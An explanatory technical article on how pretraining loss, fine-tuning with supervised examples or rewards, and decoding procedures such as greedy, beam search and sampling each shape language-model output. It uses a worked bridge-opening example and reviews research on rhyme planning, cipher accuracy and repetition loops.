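# How training objectives, decoding procedures and reward fine-tuning shape what language models do

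## The three things that shape a model's text

A large language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text and returns a probability for everything that might come next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are built around such a model, as are most coding tools and AI agents. The text a model produces depends on at least three things. First, developers train the model to predict a very large body of text by reducing a quantity called the pretraining loss. They then usually adjust the model with rewards, which make some responses more likely. Each time someone uses the model, a decoding procedure turns its probabilities into words.

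Arguments about language models often mistake the effects of one of these three things for the effects of another. "It only predicts the next word" is a claim about pretraining, yet people use it to draw conclusions about products that went through much later training. "Reinforcement learning taught it to reason" credits the rewards with an ability the model may already have had. The psychologist Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, sorts such confusions by the distinction each one misses. Calling models "just autocomplete" confuses the objective of the first training stage with the system that people eventually use. Calling them "the average of the internet" confuses the distribution a model has learned with the samples that one particular decoding setting draws from it. Lin's paper is a perspective piece and tests nothing, but both distinctions hold up and can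 be stated exactly with a little mathematics.

### Tokens, next-token distributions and whole responses

A model works on tokens, units of text that may be a whole word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a space. Developers commonly build the vocabulary of tokens by byte-pair encoding, which repeatedly replaces the most common neighbouring pair of symbols with a new symbol. *Large Language Models* (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2026)(2026) illustrates this with the text "abcababc", written in the letters a, b and c. The most common pair is "ab", so d replaces it and the text becomes "dcddc". The most common pair is now "dc", so e replaces it and the text becomes "ede". The text has shrunk from eight symbols to three, while the vocabulary has grown from three to five. For English, the procedure expands an alphabet of the order of a hundred characters into a vocabulary of the order of ten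 thousand tokens, and most common words end up as one token each.

*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) defines a language model as a function that takes a text and a token and returns the probability that the token comes next. The network computes a score for each token in its vocabulary, and an operation called softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to 1, which form the next-token distribution. The network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, are the same for every position in every text. The model outputs only probabilities, so a separate procedure has to choose the next token.

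People mostly care about whole responses, and the chain rule of probability gets from one to the other. Write $x$ for the prompt and $y_1, \dots, y_T$ for the tokens of a response. Then

$$p(y_1,\dots,y_T \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}).$$

The probability of a response is the probability of its first token, times the probability of its second token given the first, and so on through the last token, which is an end marker. *Structured Voronoi Sampling* (2023) writes the end marker's probability as a separate factor, because a response's probability has to include the probability of stopping there.

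This factorization is an identity and assumes nothing about how language works. Any distribution over finite texts can be factored this way, including one defined over whole responses. However, some sets of next-token distributions do not define a distribution over finite texts. *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* (2022) discusses this problem in detail. Suppose the end marker has probability 1/4 at the first step, 1/9 at the second, 1/16 at the third, and so on. The probability that the text never ends is then 3/4 × 8/9 × 15/16 × …, which equals one half. Working systems cap the length of a text, so the problem matters more in theory than in practice.

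The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) mentions using these probabilities to compute how likely a given text is, to sample texts, and to search for the most likely text. Pretraining does the first, on existing text, and decoding does one of the other two.

### The bridge question

Suppose many texts in a model's training data include the question of when a hypothetical bridge opened. The correct year is 1932. The answer is "Unknown" in 40% of these texts, "In 1931" in 25%, "In 1932" in 20% and "In 1933" in 15%. Assume also that a year is a single token, that the end marker always follows a complete answer, and that the model has matched these proportions exactly.

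| Response | Probability of the first token | Probability of the year, given "In" | Probability of the whole response |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Unknown" | 0.40 | – | 0.40 |
| "In 1931" | 0.60 | 0.417 | 0.25 |
| "In 1932" (true) | 0.60 | 0.333 | 0.20 |
| "In 1933" | 0.60 | 0.250 | 0.15 |

The first token is either "Unknown" or "In", and "In" has probability 0.25 + 0.20 + 0.15 = 0.60. Given "In", the year 1932 has probability 0.20 / 0.60, or one third, so by the chain rule the whole response has probability 0.60 × 1/3 = 0.20. Later calculations rely mainly on two features of the table. The most likely first token is "In", although the most likely whole response is "Unknown". The true answer also ranks third of the four responses, even though the model fits its data exactly.

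### From pretraining to output

Pretraining comes first and takes most of the time. The model learns to predict each token from the ones before it, so the correct answers are already in the text. Raschka, who writes teaching material on machine learning, explains that a chunk of five tokens yields four predictions: the second token from the first, the third from the first two, and so on. The loss is the average negative log-probability of the tokens that actually came next (the cross-entropy), and an optimiser changes the weights to reduce it. At every position the model conditions on the true preceding text, not its own predictions. Practitioners call this teacher forcing, and *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) points out that it lets the computer work on all positions in parallel.

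Language models are trained on very large amounts of text. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, reports training on 45 trillion tokens, including images. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) document two open models from the Allen Institute for AI in unusual detail. They used up to 5.9 trillion tokens for pretraining, then 100 billion tokens chosen for mathematics, code and question answering (which they call midtraining), then another 50 or 100 billion to teach the models to handle long documents. These three stages took about 47 of the roughly 56 days spent training the larger model.

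The result is a base model. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on the later stages of training, describes how a base model typically continues the user's text instead of answering it. After the bridge question, it may well produce more questions about bridges, as an exam paper would. Recent base models are less raw than this suggests. Ettinger and colleagues put instructions and worked-out reasoning into their midtraining data to prepare the model for later training. A habit found in a base model from 2025 or 2026 is therefore weak evidence of what models learn from ordinary web text.

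Supervised fine-tuning continues the training on chosen examples, each a prompt with a good response. Its objective, as Baptista and colleagues write it, is identical to the pretraining loss but uses different and usually far less data. One common change, which Raschka mentions, is to average the loss over only the response's tokens. If the examples include the bridge question with the response "In 1932", training raises the probability of "In" after the question and of "1932" after "In". Because probabilities sum to 1, alternatives such as "Unknown" and other years become less likely.

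The example responses can come from other models instead of people. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes generating much of its example data with two other companies' models and, for part of the run, keeping all of it without filtering for correctness. A model that imitates these responses can learn the other models' mistakes along with the form of an answer.

In reward fine-tuning, each complete response the model generates gets a score, and the optimiser changes the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. Under reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score comes from a second model trained to predict which responses people prefer. Under reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the outcome, for instance by comparing a number with the answer key or running software tests. Most versions also penalise drifting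 far from the starting model (the KL penalty). On the bridge question, a checker that looks for the right year would give 1 to "In 1932" and 0 to the other three responses. The word "In" gets no score of its own, and it begins the right response as well as two wrong ones.

Baptista and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning requires the model to generate text during training, while pretraining and supervised fine-tuning do not. This difference is a better guide to the training stage than the formula for the loss. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) counts the Self-Taught Reasoner among its reinforcement learning algorithms, although it uses the same next-token loss as supervised fine-tuning. The algorithm samples responses from the model, discards those with reward 0 and trains on the rest. On the bridge question, it would keep about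 one response in five.

Decoding turns a model's predictions into text without changing its weights. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and a rule picks one. The rule may take the most likely token or draw one at random from the distribution, perhaps after a setting called temperature has sharpened or flattened it. The software then appends the token to the text and runs the model again, stopping when the rule picks the end marker. Reward fine-tuning also uses a decoding procedure to generate the responses that are scored, so most diagrams are slightly misleading in placing decoding last.

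| Stage | When it acts | Does it change the weights? | What it scores | Whose text the model conditions on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Before all other stages | Yes | Each token | Given text: the true preceding tokens |
| Supervised fine-tuning | After pretraining, usually before reward fine-tuning | Yes | Each token, often only those of the response | Given text: the prompt and the example response so far |
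| Reward fine-tuning | Usually after supervised fine-tuning | Yes | The whole response | The prompt, then the model's own response so far |
| Decoding | Whenever the model generates text, including during reward fine-tuning | No | Usually the next token; some procedures compare whole responses | The prompt, then the model's own response so far |

"Given" means only that the current model did not generate the text during this training. Its author may be a person or another model.

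Some methods combine features from different rows. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), as *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes it, trains directly on pairs of chosen and rejected responses, without a separate reward model. It therefore compares whole responses without needing the model to generate new ones during training. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* describes the opposite combination, in which the model generates the text and a stronger model scores every token. The advantage is that scoring each token shows where a response went wrong, which a single score at the end does not.

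The order of the training stages also varies, and some models skip stages. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation as the standard recipe. For the earlier models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek trained separate experts for areas such as mathematics and coding, each with supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning, and merged them into one model by distillation. Of the six models in *K2-Horizon*, three went through supervised fine-tuning after reinforcement learning, two had no reinforcement learning, and the smallest had no supervised fine-tuning. Ettinger and colleagues also trained a variant that goes straight from the base model to RLVR. Attributing a behaviour to "the fine-tuning" therefore requires knowing which stages the model went through.

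Identifying the training stage behind a model's behaviour may still not be enough to explain it. DeepSeek's developers report that they made no notable changes to their fine-tuning algorithms and attribute essentially all of their gains to better training tasks and environments. This is a company's judgement of its own work, but it is a good reason not to attribute everything to the objective.

A finished product also contains software that none of the four rows covers. This software may add hidden instructions to the prompt, fetch documents, pass the model's output to other programs or block certain replies. Lin cites GeneGPT, which gave a language model access to genetics databases and scored 0.83 on a test where models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. Lin also cites DeepSeek-R1, a model whose weights anyone can download. In the company's own app, server filters interrupt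 or overwrite replies on politically sensitive topics, but some of the censorship comes from the weights. A refusal in the app could come from either source, and the only way to tell which is to run the model without the filters.

### Four inferences to test

The blogger Boris the Brave, in *Next Token Prediction is a Misleading Term*, complains of people who start from the phrase "next token predictor" and arrive at a list of things that models cannot do. That is one of several short cuts from a fact about training or decoding to a conclusion about the model, and the bridge question offers an instance of each:

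- From the loss to the mechanism: pretraining scored the model on nothing except the next token, so the network can contain nothing except statistics about which words follow which.
- From token-by-token output to the absence of planning: "In" comes out before any year does, so no year can have played a part in producing "In".
- From a decoding setting to what the model "believes": a model that always takes the likeliest token answers "In 1931" every time, so it believes that the bridge opened in 1931.
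- From a reward to a goal: a checker gave points for "In 1932", so the model now wants to give the right year, or wants the points.

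## What the pretraining loss asks for and what it leaves open

Does a network trained only on next tokens hold nothing but word statistics, and could no year have influenced the word "In"? Both questions turn on what lowers the pretraining loss. From here on, let $p$ stand for the distribution of the training text and $q$ for the model's probabilities. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ of $T$ tokens, the expected loss is

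$$L(q) = -\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log q(y_t\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})\right] = -\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\big[\log q(y\mid x)\big].$$

The two expressions are equal by the chain rule, because the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms. The losses on the single tokens therefore add up to the loss on the whole response. (Developers usually report an average per token, which changes the scale.) Adding and subtracting $\log p(y\mid x)$ splits the loss into two parts:

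$$L(q) = \underbrace{-\sum_y p(y\mid x)\log p(y\mid x)}_{\text{entropy of the text}} + \underbrace{\sum_y p(y\mid x)\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{q(y\mid x)}}_{\text{KL divergence from text to model}}.$$

The entropy measures how unpredictable the text is, and changing the model does not affect it. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when $q$ equals $p$. The loss is therefore lowest when the model reproduces the true conditional distribution, rather than when it puts all the probability on the most likely token.

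On the bridge question the entropy is 1.32 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms). The first token contributes 0.67 of that. The year contributes the other 0.65, which is 1.08 nats in the 60% of texts that give a year. No model can score below 1.32 on average, and some models that sound better score much worse:

| Probabilities the model assigns | Loss in nats | Part due to KL divergence |
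|---|---|---|
| The proportions in the text (0.40, 0.25, 0.20, 0.15) | 1.32 | 0 |
| 0.25 for each response | 1.39 | 0.07 |
| 0.97 for "Unknown", 0.01 for each of the others | 2.78 | 1.46 |
| 0.97 for "In 1932" (true), 0.01 for each of the others | 3.69 | 2.37 |

The model that puts nearly all its probability on the right year ranks last, well behind one that gives all four responses equal probability. A different model would rank first if developers counted correct guesses instead. A model that always answered "Unknown" would then get 40%, while one that sampled from the matched distribution would get 28.5%.

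Nobody knows the exact entropy of real text. The newsletter essay *The Objective Wars* recounts how Claude Shannon estimated it in 1951 at 0.6 to 1.3 bits per character (a bit is 0.69 nats) by asking people to guess the next character of a passage from about a hundred preceding ones. Assigning equal probability to 26 letters and a space gives a loss of 4.75 bits per character. Using letter frequencies lowers the loss to about 4.1 bits, using pairs of letters lowers it to 3.6, and using triples lowers it to 3.3. Each improvement reduces the KL divergence but doesn't change the entropy of English, so we can't tell from a model's loss alone how much the model can still improve.

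### How the loss on later tokens trains earlier computation

The pretraining loss scores one token at a time, but the loss on a single token can still encourage a network to look ahead. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the word "an" is a good prediction because "accountant" is likely to follow. A network that computes the likely noun first will predict the article better, and the loss on the article alone is enough to train this behavior.

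Attention provides a second route. A transformer, the kind of network behind most current language models, computes a vector of numbers at every position in every layer, which is its internal state there. Attention lets each position read the states at earlier positions. A prediction late in a text therefore depends on computation done much earlier, and reducing the loss on that prediction changes the earlier computation too. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, write the gradient, the direction in which training adjusts the weights, as a double sum:

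$$\nabla_\theta L = \sum_{i}\sum_{j\ge i}\nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_j.$$

Here $\ell_j$ is the loss on the prediction made at position $j$, and $\theta_i$ is the weights as used at position $i$. The weights are the same at every position, and the index only marks where they are used. Terms with $j=i$ train the model to predict the next token at position $i$, while terms with $j>i$ train it to compute things there that later positions can use.

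Suppose a training text continues the bridge question with "In 1932". The model has to predict "In" at the question mark and "1932" one position later, where it can use the state from the question mark. The loss on the year therefore also trains that earlier state, and the network may retrieve facts about the bridge before it produces "In". The loss allows a year to influence the word "In", but experiments are needed to tell whether it did in a given model.

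The loss is short-sighted in one respect. Pretraining does not reward a model for choosing a word because it makes the rest of the response easier, since under teacher forcing the gradient passes through internal states but never through the choice of a token. Critics of teacher forcing have built path-finding tasks on which this training fails, but the weakness those tasks expose is not an inability to compute ahead.

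### Preparing for later tokens, or leaving traces

A state can be useful at later positions even if training didn't shape it for that purpose. Wu and colleagues distinguish two possible explanations for this usefulness, pre-caching and breadcrumbs. In pre-caching, the model computes something at one position that is irrelevant to the next token because it will help at later positions. In breadcrumbs, the computation that helps predict the next token also happens to help later.

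To separate them, Wu and colleagues trained "myopic" models by removing every gradient term with $j>i$. Later positions could still read earlier states, but their losses no longer shaped those states. They first built an artificial task where preparing early should help. The model receives random numbers and sometimes has to output the sum of a sine function applied to each of the previous ten. Computing each sine as its number arrives is far easier than computing ten at once. Ordinary models reached a normalised error between 0.003 and 0.1. Myopic ones stayed between 0.97 and 1.26, where 1.26 is the error of a model that always outputs zero.

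The difference was much smaller on natural text. A GPT-2 model with 124 million weights reached a loss of 3.28 nats per token with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training, while a version that couldn't read earlier positions scored 5.33. The myopic model thus got about 94% of the benefit of context without any training signal to prepare for later tokens, which favours the breadcrumbs hypothesis. In the Pythia models, which range from 14 million to 2.8 billion weights, pre-caching became more important with size. This result is harder to interpret because the Pythia runs started from models that had already had ordinary pretraining. All the training sequences were only 64 tokens long, which leaves little room for long-range preparation.

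Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) found a larger gap in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*. They trained very small models on simple children's stories and measured a loss of 2.53 with ordinary training and 3.29 with myopic training. The two gaps are not directly comparable, because Wu and colleagues still let later losses train the weights with which attention reads earlier states, whereas Rofin and colleagues blocked that signal too. The stricter block may account for part of the difference. Their models did not need pre-caching to represent grammar, since parts of speech and grammatical relations were about equally easy to read from the internal states of both kinds of model. Pre-caching did help the models represent a more global property, which was how far into the story a token stood.

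Rofin and colleagues identify a third way a seemingly useless computation can arise. The same weights act at every position, so something the network learns because it helps at one position also runs at positions where it doesn't. They traced this in a model trained on move sequences from the board game Othello, where some squares have no bearing on which moves are legal next. Shared weights and the losses on later moves led the model to represent those squares, while the loss on the immediate next move had no measurable effect. The model represented them better than chance, though less well than the squares that did affect which moves were legal next.

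Long-range preparation may still be uncommon in ordinary prose. In Gemma 2, a Google model with about 2 billion weights, Rofin and colleagues found that the features with the most influence on later predictions were less useful than others for decoding upcoming tokens. They take this as strong evidence for breadcrumbs, although they examined only the finished model and looked at most five tokens ahead. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that how far ahead models prepare depends on the data. In models trained on text from an artificial grammar, the computation before an output carried information mainly about the next few tokens, whereas in models trained to find paths through a graph, it carried a relatively large amount of information about tokens further ahead.

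### Planning a word before writing it

Such averages could hide a few situations in which a model prepares a particular word in advance. Rhyming couplets have become the usual test for this, because the last word of the second line has to rhyme with the last word of the first.

Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published the best-known result in 2025, in the company's online journal Transformer Circuits Thread. They studied the chat model Claude 3.5 Haiku using a transcoder, a second network that re-expresses a model's internal states as many features, each ideally standing for one concept. In the example from Anthropic's summary for general readers, the first line is "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and the model's second line ends in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the newline, before the model began the second line.

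The researchers then altered those features. When they suppressed the features for "rabbit", the model also changed the words leading up to the rhyme, replacing the "like" of "like a starving rabbit" with a transition that suited "habit". In 25 randomly chosen poems, they injected the features for "rabbit" or "green", and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. After a first line about the moon's "gentle light", it had originally written "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which no longer rhymes but leads up to the new last word. One of the examples for "rabbit" ends in "a timid hare", so the features seem to represent a meaning as well as a particular word.

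The suppression test is stronger evidence than the injection test because it removes something the model was using, while an injection shows only what the model can be made to do. *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) describes the limits of both. The original study found planned-word features in only about half of the poems. It used a single poem to show that the intervention works only at the newline, and it didn't report how strong the intervention was. The model and the transcoder are private, so nobody outside Anthropic has checked the result from end to end. Claude 3.5 Haiku had also been fine-tuned, so the study can't determine how much of the planning came from pretraining.

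Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, studied the question in open models (Ameisen works at Anthropic, so the work is not fully independent). They count a model as planning only if its internal representation of a future word causes it both to produce that word later (forward planning) and to write a context that suits the word (backward planning). Being able to read a future word off the internal states satisfies neither condition, since a model that always counts 0, 2, 4, 6 has predictable outputs but needs no plan.

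On the "a" or "an" task, small Qwen-3 models always chose "a", while the model with 14 billion weights got more than 80% of the "an" cases right. Its states contained features for the coming noun, such as "accountant", and switching them off made "an" less likely. Most of this effect disappeared when all the other features were frozen. The noun features must therefore work largely through intermediate steps, as a plan would, rather than by resembling the word "an" numerically and raising its probability directly.

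Line breaks are another case of planning one word ahead. Much training text has a fixed line width, and to predict a newline correctly a model has to compare the space left with the length of the next word. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026, first published by Anthropic in October 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. In its example, the limit is 50 characters and the current line has reached 42. "Tin" would bring the line to 46, which fits, but "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the line has to break first. The study found features for the current count, the line width, the characters remaining and the planned next word, which together determine whether the model predicts a newline. Replacing the internal representation of the current count with that of another count changed whether the model predicted a newline. Erasing the representation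 raised the loss substantially only where a newline came next. Gurnee and colleagues note that even very small models can break lines correctly. The task is also common in pretraining text, so pretraining is a more plausible source of the planning here than it is for the rhymes.

In both tasks the later word determines the next token, so the loss on that token is enough to train the model to look ahead. A rhyming word is several words away, and the results from open models are more mixed in that case.

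Hanna and Ameisen changed the rhyme features at the end of the first line in 8- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen-3 models. The second line then ended in the new rhyme up to about 40% of the time, against a normal rhyming rate of about 60%, which is evidence of forward planning. The rewritten second line didn't make the new rhyme more likely than the original second line did, so there was little sign of backward planning. The models mostly began the second line without a plan. Near its end, features that mark the approaching end of a line directed attention back to the first line and retrieved the rhyme sound.

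*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) shows that a model may not use information that can be read from its internal state. Ma and Rui trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the coming rhyme word from the state at the newline, and the probes worked in the largest Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models. They then replaced that state with one from a poem with a different rhyme. Gemma-3-27B switched to the other rhyme in 63% of samples at the most effective layer, but Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B almost never did. Their rhymes did change, at every layer, when the state at the last word of the first line was replaced. The information was present at the newline in all three models, but only Gemma used it there. The experiment used five pairs of prompts, and the 95% interval for the 63% figure is 48% to 78%.

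Jacopin looked for the newline plan in four smaller base models, with 0.6 to 2.6 billion weights, and could not find it. In one of them, a word injected at the newline became the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 samples, but the rhyme did not change. Because open transcoders might miss the relevant features, Jacopin also replaced the whole newline state in one model with the state from a nearly identical poem that had a different rhyme. The rhyme changed to the other poem's in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement, a difference that chance could explain. He describes this as a boundary condition, not a refutation, because Claude 3.5 Haiku is far larger.

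*What's the plan?* (2026), however, reports signs of planning in even the smallest models it tested, though the signs are weaker in those models, and it finds the planned rhyme represented at the end of the first line. This is compatible with the failures at the newline, because a model can attend to the last word of the first line throughout the second. It can therefore rhyme without copying the sound anywhere else or settling on a word early. The evidence supports planning a word or so ahead in several models. It supports planning across a whole line in Claude 3.5 Haiku and, in a weaker sense, in Gemma-3-27B, where the state at the newline controls the rhyme but nobody has shown that it shapes the words in between.

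Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models learn to plan late because planning is demanding and they first learn easier ways to reduce the loss. They also suspect that on-policy reinforcement learning encourages planning more strongly, because a model has to continue from its own poor choices. If so, some of a chat model's planning would come from this training.

### Why improbable answers are harder

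The same training also leaves weaknesses on tasks that involve no uncertainty. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy and colleagues argued that a system trained to predict internet text should remain sensitive to the probability of word sequences, even when that probability is irrelevant to the task. They predicted that accuracy would depend on how probable the correct answer is as text and, to a lesser degree, on how probable the input is.

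Shift ciphers can test whether a language model's accuracy depends on how probable the answer is. A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places along the alphabet, so decoding takes the same steps whether the message is a common sentence or an odd string of words. Language models still did better on the common sentences. The follow-up *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) repeated the tests on OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model trained with reinforcement learning to write out long working before answering. On shift ciphers, o1's accuracy ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. Across four tasks, including Pig Latin and reversing a list of words, o1 often beat the other models but, like them, did better when the answer was more probable. It also tended to use more tokens on the improbable cases.

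Suppose a model's imperfect work on a cipher favours an unusual word over a common one by 5 to 1, but the common word is 20 times as frequent in such a sentence. Combining the two gives odds of 4 to 1 for the common word. This is the best way to use uncertain evidence on ordinary text, where it corrects many slips, but it introduces errors when the message is deliberately odd. More accurate work on the cipher would reduce these errors without any change to the training objective, since evidence of 100 to 1 would outweigh the 20 to 1 prior.

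The o1 figures are from 2024 and don't indicate how accurate models released in 2026 are, but they show that reward fine-tuning had reduced one reasoning model's dependence on probability without removing it. The experiment is also easy to adapt. A tester keeps the procedure fixed, varies only how probable the text of the correct answer is, and checks whether accuracy changes.

### What the loss settles, and what developers choose

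The pretraining loss trains a model to reproduce the conditional distribution of next tokens on text like the training text, but it doesn't specify how the model computes that distribution. For example, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-32B both write couplets, but they represent the rhyme in different places internally. The description "just a next-token predictor" fits both equally well, so it leaves out this difference.

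The loss also doesn't determine how a model responds to unusual text. Each prompt counts in proportion to how often it occurs in training, so a prompt that never occurs contributes nothing, and two models with identical losses can respond to it quite differently. Their responses depend on how the computation they learned from other text generalizes, which the loss doesn't directly measure.

Truth affects the loss only through its effect on what people write. The 20% that the optimal model gives to the bridge's true year matches how often the texts give that year, which can differ from how likely the year is to be correct. Context can raise that 20%. Suppose half of the texts are reference works, where "In 1932" appears 35% of the time, and half are forum posts, where it appears 5% of the time. The overall share is still 20%, but a model that can tell the two kinds apart gets a lower loss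 by predicting 35% in reference works and 5% in forum posts. The prompt then influences which group of writers the model imitates.

Developers can change the target by choosing and weighting the data. Tripling the weight of texts that answer "In 1932" would raise the true answer's probability from 20% to 43% and make it the most likely response. Nobody can sort trillions of tokens by truth, so developers favour sources and subjects they trust, as the Allen Institute did in the midtraining of Olmo 3. Reweighting also changes the lowest reachable loss, which would fall from 1.32 to 1.27 nats for the bridge question, so a lower loss on a different dataset doesn't by itself indicate a better model.

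The loss is also a choice, and *The Objective Wars* traces the main alternatives. Google's 2018 model BERT learned to predict a hidden 15% of the tokens from the words on both sides. That suits classification and search better than writing, and the visible 85% of the tokens produce no training signal. Fill-in-the-middle keeps the next-token loss but moves a passage from the middle of a document to its end, so the model learns to write the passage using the text before and after it. OpenAI's researchers recommended doing this to 50–90% of the training data for code models and found no measurable harm to ordinary generation. Diffusion language models start from fully masked text and learn to fill it in over several steps, often many tokens at once.

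Multi-token prediction bears most directly on planning. The model gets extra outputs that predict the second, third or later token ahead, and training adds up their losses. After the bridge question, the output for the second token ahead would have to assign 0.25 to "1931", 0.20 to "1932", 0.15 to "1933" and 0.40 to the end marker that follows "Unknown". This trains the state at the question mark on the year directly, rather than through attention from a later position. DeepSeek and several other developers of open models use the method. Whether it improves what a model learns is still disputed. Its clearer advantage is speed, because the extra outputs draft several tokens that the model then checks in a single pass. The original paper, from Meta, reported generation about three times as fast.

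## Choosing a decoding procedure

The model in the bridge question gives 40% to "Unknown" and 20% to the true year, but a user sees only one response. Depending on the decoding procedure, the same weights can produce "Unknown" every time, "In 1931" every time, or one of the four responses at random. Some procedures search for a probable response, and others draw one at random. $q$ again stands for the model's probabilities.

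### Searching for a probable response

Greedy decoding takes the most likely token at each step and stops at the end marker. It takes little compute and has no settings to tune. On the bridge question, it takes "In" (0.60) and then "1931" (0.417), so the response it returns has probability 0.25, although "Unknown" has probability 0.40. This happens because the 0.60 for "In" is split among three different years, and greedy decoding chooses "In" before it compares them.

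Beam search delays committing to one candidate by keeping several, called beams. At each step it extends every unfinished candidate with every possible token, multiplies the candidate's probability by the new token's, and keeps the $n$ most probable results. It stops when the best candidate ends with the end marker. On the bridge question, beam search with two beams keeps both "In" and "Unknown" after the first step. After the second step, the finished response "Unknown" still has probability 0.40 and the best continuation of "In" has 0.25, so beam search returns "Unknown". With one beam, beam search is the same as greedy decoding.

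According to *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, beam search works well where output length is fairly predictable, as in translation and summarisation, and less well for dialogue or stories. It isn't guaranteed to find the most likely output. *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) measured how often it fails to do so, using a model that translated 2,169 English sentences into German. Greedy decoding missed the most likely translation for 73.6% of the sentences, and beam search with ten beams missed it for 57.7%. Using a hundred beams took ten times as long as using ten and still missed it for 53.6%.

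Counting the misses required an exact search. There are too many possible translations to list, but adding a token can only lower a text's probability. If a partial translation is already less probable than some complete one, the search can therefore discard it and all its continuations, because none of them can be the most probable translation.

### Why the likeliest text is often bad

Stahlberg and Byrne found that for 51.8% of the sentences, the most likely translation was empty, containing only the end marker. Exact search, which always finds the most likely translation, scored 2.1 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a human translation, while ten-beam search scored 30.3. Beam search produced decent translations because it often failed to find the most likely one. Dividing the model's score for each translation by its length, a common remedy, got rid of the short outputs. Even then, exact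 search scored slightly below ordinary ten-beam search (36.4 against 37.0 on the subset of sentences where they could run exact search).

Stahlberg and Byrne had some reason to blame the model, since a stronger one gave the empty translation the highest probability for only 25.8% of sentences. But Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, show that even a perfectly trained model can have this problem. Suppose a sentence has 20 equally likely good translations, and a small share of the training examples contain one of 10 equally likely bad outputs instead. A good translation remains the most likely output as long as the bad share is below one third. Now suppose the task is to write the abstract of a scientific paper, which has perhaps $2^{100}$ good versions. Each good version then has such a tiny probability that a bad output is the most likely one once the bad share exceeds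 about $8\times10^{-30}$. If one training example in a trillion were bad, a perfect model would rank a bad output first, but sampling from it would produce a bad output only about once in a trillion tries.

The bridge question shows this effect mildly, because the 60% for years is split among three answers. If half of the writers who answer "In 1931" had instead written "It opened in 1931", each wording would have a probability of 0.125, and "Unknown" would be further ahead even though the writers' beliefs about the bridge were the same.

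Yoshida and colleagues ran exact search on the 7-billion-weight LLaMA, a base model from 2023, and found that its likeliest response was empty for 70.7% of 1,000 prompts. For two fine-tuned versions, Alpaca and Guanaco, the rates were 16% and 7.7%. When the base model's likeliest response wasn't empty, the prompt usually asked for a fact with a single answer, as the argument predicts. These models are now old, but the argument doesn't depend on size, because the more good answers an open-ended question has, the less probability each one gets. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (2024) mentions another explanation, that the likeliest texts have so little probability that small estimation errors can decide which one ranks first.

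Another kind of noise has the opposite effect. If a model learns perfectly from 100-word stories in which one word in ten, at random, is misspelled, its sampled stories will contain ten errors on average, and only about one in 38,000 will contain none. The most likely story contains no errors, because the correct spelling is more probable than any misspelling at every position. Sampling is vulnerable to bad outputs that are common, even if they all differ, whereas search is vulnerable to a few bad outputs if they are always the same.

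### Repetition loops

Long outputs can also get stuck in repetition. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) gave GPT-2 the opening of a news story about unicorns in the Andes. With 32 beams, the model was soon repeating the name of a Mexican university over and over. This happened partly because of the model's probabilities. For the vast majority of phrases they tested, each repetition made the next one more likely, so a procedure that always follows high probability cannot escape the loop. *Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production* (2025) describes the same feedback in deployed systems, where greedy decoding may keep repeating text until it reaches the length limit.

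Loops became less common as data improved and models grew, but they returned with reasoning models. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, tested open reasoning models on problems from a high-school mathematics contest. They counted a response as looping if the same 30-gram (a run of 30 consecutive units of text) appeared at least 20 times. At low temperature, a 1.5-billion-weight model trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 looped in 76% of responses, and a 32-billion-weight one in 37%. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30%, but its teacher, QwQ-32B, in only 4%. Several ordinary instruction-following models hardly looped at all. These are open models from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages may not apply to the largest models of late 2026.

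A student that copied its teacher's distribution perfectly would loop no more often than the teacher, so the gap between them implies that the copy is imperfect. Pipis and colleagues suggest how this could cause looping. Suppose that, at a given point, the teacher's solutions move forward with probability 0.7 and restate an earlier fact with probability 0.3. If the student can't distinguish the right next step from four other plausible ones, its loss is lowest when it gives each of the five a probability of 0.14. Restating the fact, at 0.3, is now the most likely option, so greedy decoding restates it, returns to much the same situation, and restates it again.

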